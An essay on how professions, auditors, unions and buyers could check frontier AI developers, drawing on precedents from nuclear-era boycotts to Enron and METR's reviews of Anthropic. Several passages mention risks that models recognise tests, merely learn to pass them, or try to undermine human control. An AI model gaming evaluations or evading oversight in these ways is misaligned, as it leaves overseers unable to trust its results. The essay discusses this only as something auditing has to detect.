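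Courts are already hearing claims about smaller harms. For example, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT are suing OpenAI. Cases like theirs may establish what care a developer owes the public, and they can force companies to hand over internal documents that outsiders would otherwise never see. But a judge can't learn much from these cases about how to prevent an engineered pandemic.

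Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit that uses the law against dangerous technology, works more directly on catastrophic risk. It endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside unions, religious groups and AI safety campaigners. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, also helped organise a 2025 open letter that asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from ending its non-profit parent's control over it.

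The two officials allowed a restructuring that October but attached conditions. OpenAI's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions, and a safety committee can halt the release of a model. The letter may have helped, although both offices were already investigating and many other groups had objected. The outcome shows how much lawyers can do when a company needs an official's consent. The conditions also govern the developer's internal decisions, over which insurers and injured customers have little influence.

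### Bar associations

Much of the organised bar's work on AI concerns lawyers' own use of it. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, covers duties such as checking AI-written work, protecting clients' confidential information and charging fair fees. But in Resolution 604, adopted in February 2023, the association also urged organisations that develop or use AI to keep their systems under human authority and control, and to accept responsibility for the harm they cause. The resolution was a general statement about accountability rather than a policy on catastrophe, but since the association has already endorsed human control, it could reasonably ask what the law should require when a developer can't guarantee it.

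A campaigning group of lawyers helped bring about the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. On AI, bar associations, which write the model rules on confidentiality, could consider whether a lawyer who learns of a serious but uncertain danger to millions of people should be allowed to report it to a regulator. This would be a more modest step, and they could take it without judging how likely extinction is. Many lawyers would oppose allowing such reports, because clients who fear disclosure may stop telling their lawyers about problems early enough to fix them.

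## When does a profession have force by withholding its approval or its labour?

Lawyers can also refuse to work. In September 1983 about a hundred lawyers in Washington, DC, who made their living defending people too poor to pay, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The courts could not try defendants without lawyers, and few others wanted the work at the existing fees, so the city gave in within two weeks. The Federal Trade Commission then took action against the lawyers, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that they had illegally conspired to fix prices, rejecting their defence that better pay would mean better representation for the poor.

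The case suggests that a refusal has force when others cannot proceed without the profession's consent, its members act together, and substitutes are scarce. The courts needed the lawyers' consent because the constitution entitles poor defendants to a lawyer. The Washington lawyers won without a law or code of conduct to protect those who refused, but a profession that expects to refuse more than once will probably need that protection.

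### Beds for a war overseas

In the early 1980s the US Department of Defense had 18,000 beds in its American hospitals and wanted civilian hospitals to promise it another 50,000. *The Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System (CMCHS) in the USA* (2012) reports the department's reasoning that the armed forces had had time to build hospitals and train staff in earlier wars, but the next war could begin with very little warning. Hospitals that joined the system would discharge "noncritical" patients to make room for wounded soldiers.

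Physicians for Social Responsibility urged hospitals not to join, arguing that readiness for mass casualties would make leaders more willing to let a war turn nuclear. It also suspected that the beds were meant for victims of a limited nuclear war, which the department denied. In November 1981 Cambridge City Hospital became the first Harvard-affiliated hospital to refuse, because joining "could be interpreted as pro-nuclear" (Baughman, 1981, *Hospital Rejects War Injury Plan*). San Francisco General Hospital and the University of California did not adopt the plan either.

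Despite the boycott, hospitals committed most of the beds the Pentagon needed. Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982) reports that 433 hospitals had committed nearly 36,000 beds, or 72% of the target. The American Medical Association and the American Hospital Association endorsed the plan. *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care*, from AUSA, an association that supports the US Army, accused the boycotters of holding soldiers' lives hostage but admitted the boycotters were persuading hospitals "with some success". Officials later said the full 50,000 beds were in place and they had never had to conscript a hospital.

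The boycott failed mainly because beds in one hospital could substitute for beds in another. It also deserves little credit for changes to the plan, since government auditors had already recommended suspending the plan before the boycott began, in GAO's *Implementation of a Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System Should Be Suspended* (October 1979). GAO's *The Congress Should Mandate Formation of a Military-VA-Civilian Contingency Hospital System* (1980) recommended that veterans' hospitals do more of the work, and in 1982 Congress gave them a formal backup role.

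The government then made refusal much harder by widening the plan's purpose. According to *National Disaster Medical System* (2012), the new system also relied on voluntary bed pledges, but it covered large civilian disasters as well as war. A hospital that objected to war planning would now have to stay out of earthquake relief too. A military document published by GulfLINK (1996), an archive of Gulf War records, lists 105,000 beds in this system, more than twice the number the doctors had opposed, as a reserve for when military and veterans' hospitals run short. The *NDMS Pilot Program Presentation* (2022) describes work in five regions to prepare the system for casualties from "an overseas wartime contingency".

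### Refusing Star Wars money

In 1985, science faculty at Cornell and the University of Illinois began a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's Star Wars programme. By October the pledge had spread to more than 40 campuses. Most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, as had a third of Harvard's physicists. The Harvard Crimson (1985) found the unanimity remarkable. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) cites a count of 6,500 signatories by May 1986. *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research* describes a similar pledge in Britain.

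The signatories could not have deprived the programme of labour. Its research office received about 3,000 inquiries from academics in 1985, and weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the work. In their pledge, reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS), the signatories instead emphasised reputation. They argued that scientists who took the money would lend their university's name to a dubious programme just when its managers wanted prestigious institutions to help win over Congress. At Princeton, where most of the physics and mathematics faculties signed, scientists told reporters they hoped to show that the scientific community did not support SDI, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’*.

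A petition can't show what the people who didn't sign think, so the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a poll of 549 physicists chosen at random from the American Physical Society's members. They opposed SDI by nearly two to one. A rival group that supported SDI had about 90 members. These numbers made it difficult to dismiss the pledge as the work of a few activists, though some who shared its aim still disliked the method. Ruina, for example, was deeply concerned about SDI but warned in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* against pressuring colleagues to turn down research money.

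Congress regularly gave SDI less than Reagan requested, but still billions of dollars a year, and the programme survived until 1993. The pledge may have added to the doubts in Congress, as may a 1987 American Physical Society report on laser and particle-beam weapons, which questioned several of the programme's basic assumptions, according to Gwynne's *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*. The society had not asked anyone to refuse anything, but its experts had studied classified material, so the programme's managers could not easily dismiss them as uninformed. I would guess that doctors, biologists and engineers who want to influence AI developers will also need similar access.

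### Doctors in the execution chamber

The American Medical Association's code of ethics forbids doctors to take part in executions. They may not choose the drugs, insert the intravenous line or monitor the prisoner, though they may certify a death once someone else has declared it. The code lets each doctor decide what to think of the death penalty, so supporters and opponents can both follow it.

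The refusal had most force when a court required a doctor's help for an execution to go ahead as planned. In February 2006 a federal judge told California that it could use its usual three drugs on Michael Morales only if an anaesthesia expert made sure he was unconscious. Two anaesthesiologists agreed, then withdrew hours before the execution when they learned that they might have to intervene if he woke up. The judge had also allowed a single-drug method, but the state could not find a licensed professional willing to inject the drug. California has not executed anyone since, although later lawsuits and the governor's 2019 moratorium explain much of the delay.

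Missouri avoided complying with a similar order. The state wrote to 298 anaesthesiologists that year and none would help, but in 2007 an appeals court ruled that it didn't need an anaesthesiologist. In North Carolina, the medical board threatened to discipline doctors who took part in executions. The state's supreme court ruled in 2009 that the board could not, because a statute required a doctor to be present. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology threatened a stronger sanction, warning that members who took part could lose their board certification, which many hospitals require. Because that board is private, a state can't overrule it as easily as its own licensing board.

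States have mostly turned to paramedics, nurses and prison staff, and many keep the participants' names secret. Some doctors still take part despite the code. In 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas, which doesn't require access to a vein. American states carried out more than 40 executions in 2025. The doctors' refusal delayed some executions for years and protected doctors who wanted no part in them, but it didn't stop governments that were willing to change the method.

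### The engineer's seal

An engineer's refusal is harder to get around. In most of the United States, nobody can get a permit for a large building until a licensed engineer has sealed the structural drawings. If one engineer refuses, the client can turn only to other licensed engineers, who can also lose their licences for approving a bad design. An engineer under pressure from a client can point to that risk.

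The seal is only as reliable as the engineer's checks. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed two sets of shorter rods instead, so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the drawings without doing the calculation that would have revealed the extra load. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers responsible.

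Many American engineers never need a licence, because most states exempt those who work for manufacturers or utilities. In September 2018 a gas company working north of Boston let high-pressure gas into low-pressure pipes, and the resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than a hundred buildings. Massachusetts had not required a licensed engineer to approve the plans, but it removed the exemption for gas work before the end of the year. A legislature could require a licensed engineer to approve certain AI systems just as quickly after an accident, but it would need people qualified to approve them.

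The United States had a licensing exam for software engineers from 2013 to 2019. Only 81 people took it, and the examiners dropped it. Few engineers had reason to get licensed, because almost no employer or law required a licensed engineer's signature on software.

Engineering bodies have so far concentrated on how their own members use AI. In 2024 the American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers found in one case that an engineer had acted unethically by relying on AI-assisted designs without checking them properly. These positions protect the value of an engineer's seal on a bridge design, but an AI model can be released without one.

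### The regulator who can say no

After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required the operators of offshore installations to write safety cases. The operator sets out what could go wrong, what will prevent it and why the remaining risk is acceptable. An installation can't operate until the regulator has accepted its case, so the burden of showing that it is safe is on the operator, not on officials.

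The American drug regulator Frances Kelsey used a similar power against thalidomide. From September 1960 she repeatedly refused to approve the drug because the company's evidence was inadequate, although she didn't yet know it caused birth defects. The company withdrew its application in March 1962. Kelsey was a doctor and pharmacologist, but her refusal worked because the company couldn't sell the drug without her agency's approval.

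A safety case can also be written and approved without a proper check that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards they identified unresolved, and the independent adviser had approved their work without checking it properly.

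Twenty-five leading experts asked governments in 2024 to require safety cases for AI and to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. Part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is already structured much like a safety case. The report makes eight numbered claims about misalignment, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and supports them with narrower claims. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic's researchers believe. But Anthropic did not need a regulator to accept the report before using the models.

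Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors could yet verify such claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, and a model that does well on a test of its behaviour may only have learned to pass the test. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop standards. An engineer who signed a safety case for loss of control today would be vouching for a personal judgement, because the profession has no agreed calculation to check.

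### Paid by the client

American law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, but it lets them choose and pay the auditor. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, earned $25 million in 2000 for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's accounting experts, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after admitting it had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars.

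Andersen's staff had also shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002, and it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, too late to save the firm. Congress responded to the scandals by creating a board to inspect auditors. It also banned auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and required the lead partner on each audit to change every five years, but companies still pay their auditors.

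A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, suggests that the way auditors are chosen, paid and checked greatly affects how honestly they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and their plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much difference the central payment made by itself.

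### Who signs for a frontier model?

An AI developer needs outside approval for much of what it does, but not for the steps that matter most to catastrophic risk:

| Step | Whose approval American law requires |
|---|---|
| Constructing a data centre | Licensed engineers and local officials |
| Selling shares to the public | An independent accountant, for the financial statements |
| Selling software that diagnoses disease | Usually the Food and Drug Administration |
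| Training a frontier model | Nobody outside the company |
| Using it inside the company | Nobody outside the company |
| Releasing it for general use | Nobody outside the company |

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal, but developers don't need the Commission's approval before release.

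In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It calls for external reviews but creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

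A company can also promise to stop itself, but it can later change the promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a company achieves little by stopping alone, but an engineer can't drop the requirement for a seal because a competitor builds faster.

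### What METR can and cannot do

METR has come closest to acting as an auditor of frontier developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part in the pilot voluntarily. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, and judged that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. That judgement had no legal effect, whereas an accountant who reached a similar one about Anthropic's financial statements could have held up its share sale.

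METR's October review covered the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" because they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. A good auditor would give roughly this opinion on accounts that look correct but come from a company with poor bookkeeping.

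Anthropic has since given METR much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need to know more of what the company knows, and should not own its shares or depend on it financially. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian report (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

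These are better terms than most outside critics get, but they have limits. METR reported in its November assessment that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the key evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the assessment. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't remove those supervisors.

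METR says it doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations, which avoids Andersen's main problem. But it still depends on them for access, and a company that dislikes its findings can invite another evaluator. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that began as Andersen's consulting arm and separated from it before Enron collapsed. Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude. American rules would not let an accountant audit a company with which it had such close business ties, though the partnership doesn't show that Accenture's assessment will be lenient.

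### Towards an assurance profession

Several groups are trying to turn AI auditing into a profession. In September 2025 the British government announced plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework for people who check AI systems, as steps towards professional certification. ISACA, an association of information systems auditors, introduced a qualification in auditing AI the same year. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched an institute to develop standards for auditing frontier developers.

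A code and a qualification would let a professional body expel an auditor who signed a misleading report, but they would not make developers hire auditors, as the failed software engineering exam shows. A law could require an audit before a company uses or releases a model above a certain level of ability. A public body or an industry fund should choose and pay the auditor, as in the Gujarat trial. Auditors would need some measurement methods that Cotra says don't exist, so at first they might only be able to confirm narrower facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described and monitored its agents as it promised.

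### Experts who train the models

Doctors, lawyers and scientists have a more direct connection to AI models, because developers pay them to help train and test the models. An expert might write a difficult task and a list of points that a good answer should cover. The model attempts the task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 doctors who had between them practised in 60 countries wrote 48,562 such criteria.

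A doctor can't withdraw this work once the company has it. In HealthBench, an AI model applies the doctors' criteria, so OpenAI can run the test again without paying them. Newer models also leave doctors less to add. Doctors who were shown answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models could write better ones, but they could not improve on answers from its April 2025 models. This was one test of written answers, and it didn't measure many things that doctors know. Even so, developers would find replacements for striking doctors much more easily than the Washington courts found lawyers.

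Organising a strike would be difficult. Many of the experts are freelancers in different countries who find work through recruitment companies and never meet. American freelancers lack the legal protection that employees have when they strike, and the 1990 ruling against the Washington lawyers would make it risky for them to jointly refuse to work until they were paid more. A refusal for purely political reasons, with no demands about pay, would be easier to defend in court because the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott in 1982.

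A developer's own researchers have more leverage. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The employees were hard to replace, acted together and had a job offer from Microsoft. A pending sale of their shares also gave them a financial interest in the result. There is no comparable example of researchers using this leverage to stop a dangerous model.

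AI may weaken AI researchers' bargaining position too. According to Calvin's list, as Mowshowitz reproduces it, Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks at Anthropic. If that share keeps rising, a walkout by human researchers will slow the company less each year. Researchers who might refuse to continue would therefore do better to agree on their conditions soon, while the company still needs their labour.

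Outside experts may keep their leverage over approval for longer, because a company can't get independent approval from its own AI. A developer that wants to tell the public that biologists have tested its model needs biologists with reputations to lose. They could agree to take part only if they may publish their results, including unfavourable ones, after removing details that would help someone make a weapon. This resembles the SDI pledge because scientists withhold their good name, but biologists who take part on these terms can still do useful safety work. If they refused all contact, less careful people might run the tests instead.

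The medical code on executions forbids doctors to take part in them but takes no side on the death penalty. A code for biologists could similarly forbid members to help improve a model's ability to design pathogens unless the developer had agreed to safeguards, without taking a position on AI in general. Developers could still hire biologists who ignored the code, as prisons hire doctors who ignore theirs. But a young scientist who wanted to refuse could cite the code rather than personal discomfort, and would be in a stronger position if universities agreed not to punish the refusal.

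### Hospitals and firms as buyers

Developers need customers, so buyers have some of the power that individual experts lack. A hospital could require its AI supplier to report serious incidents within days, provide the latest outside evaluation and keep the hospital's systems usable if the AI fails. Many American hospitals already buy supplies through purchasing groups, which could put the same terms in every contract. Law firms and banks could do the same, and many have reason to, because insurers are excluding AI from ordinary business policies.

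Payment card companies offer a precedent. They require shops to meet a common security standard, and a shop that ignores it risks fines or losing the ability to take cards. The standard works because few shops can do without cards. A single hospital has no such leverage over an AI developer, which can sell to other hospitals, just as the Pentagon could find beds in them. Even a large purchasing group would have leverage only if it were willing to go without a product its doctors like.

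Buyers also care most about the product they use. A hospital will want evidence that its note-taking software doesn't invent symptoms, but it gains little by paying more to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that would affect everyone. Contracts could still cover a developer's conduct beyond the product, for example by requiring outside evaluation of models used only inside the company. Governments would be better placed to demand this, because they buy on a large scale and are responsible for public safety.

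### Unions

Unions have more experience of collective refusal than professional associations do, and American law protects their members when they strike over pay and conditions. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which calls for keeping people in charge of AI, lists roughly 40 groups at the top, including three labour organisations: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the main American union federation. The list includes no professional association of doctors, lawyers or engineers.

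SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has used a strike to limit how studios use AI. Its members stopped work for 118 days in 2023, and the agreement that followed required studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and to pay for its use. The strike had force because studios needed the actors and the union could stop most of them from working. But the actors were bargaining over their own faces and voices, and they couldn't have made OpenAI delay a model by refusing to appear in films.

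The teachers' union has closer ties to the developers, having accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 for an academy to train teachers in AI. The academy gives the union regular contact with the companies, but it is unclear whether the union would give up the money over a safety dispute. Its endorsement of the declaration did not commit its members to refuse any work.

Unions could contribute more through the contracts they already negotiate. Unions that represent nurses, including the American Federation of Teachers, could bargain for paid time to practise running a ward without AI or computers, much as the World Medical Association recommends for doctors.
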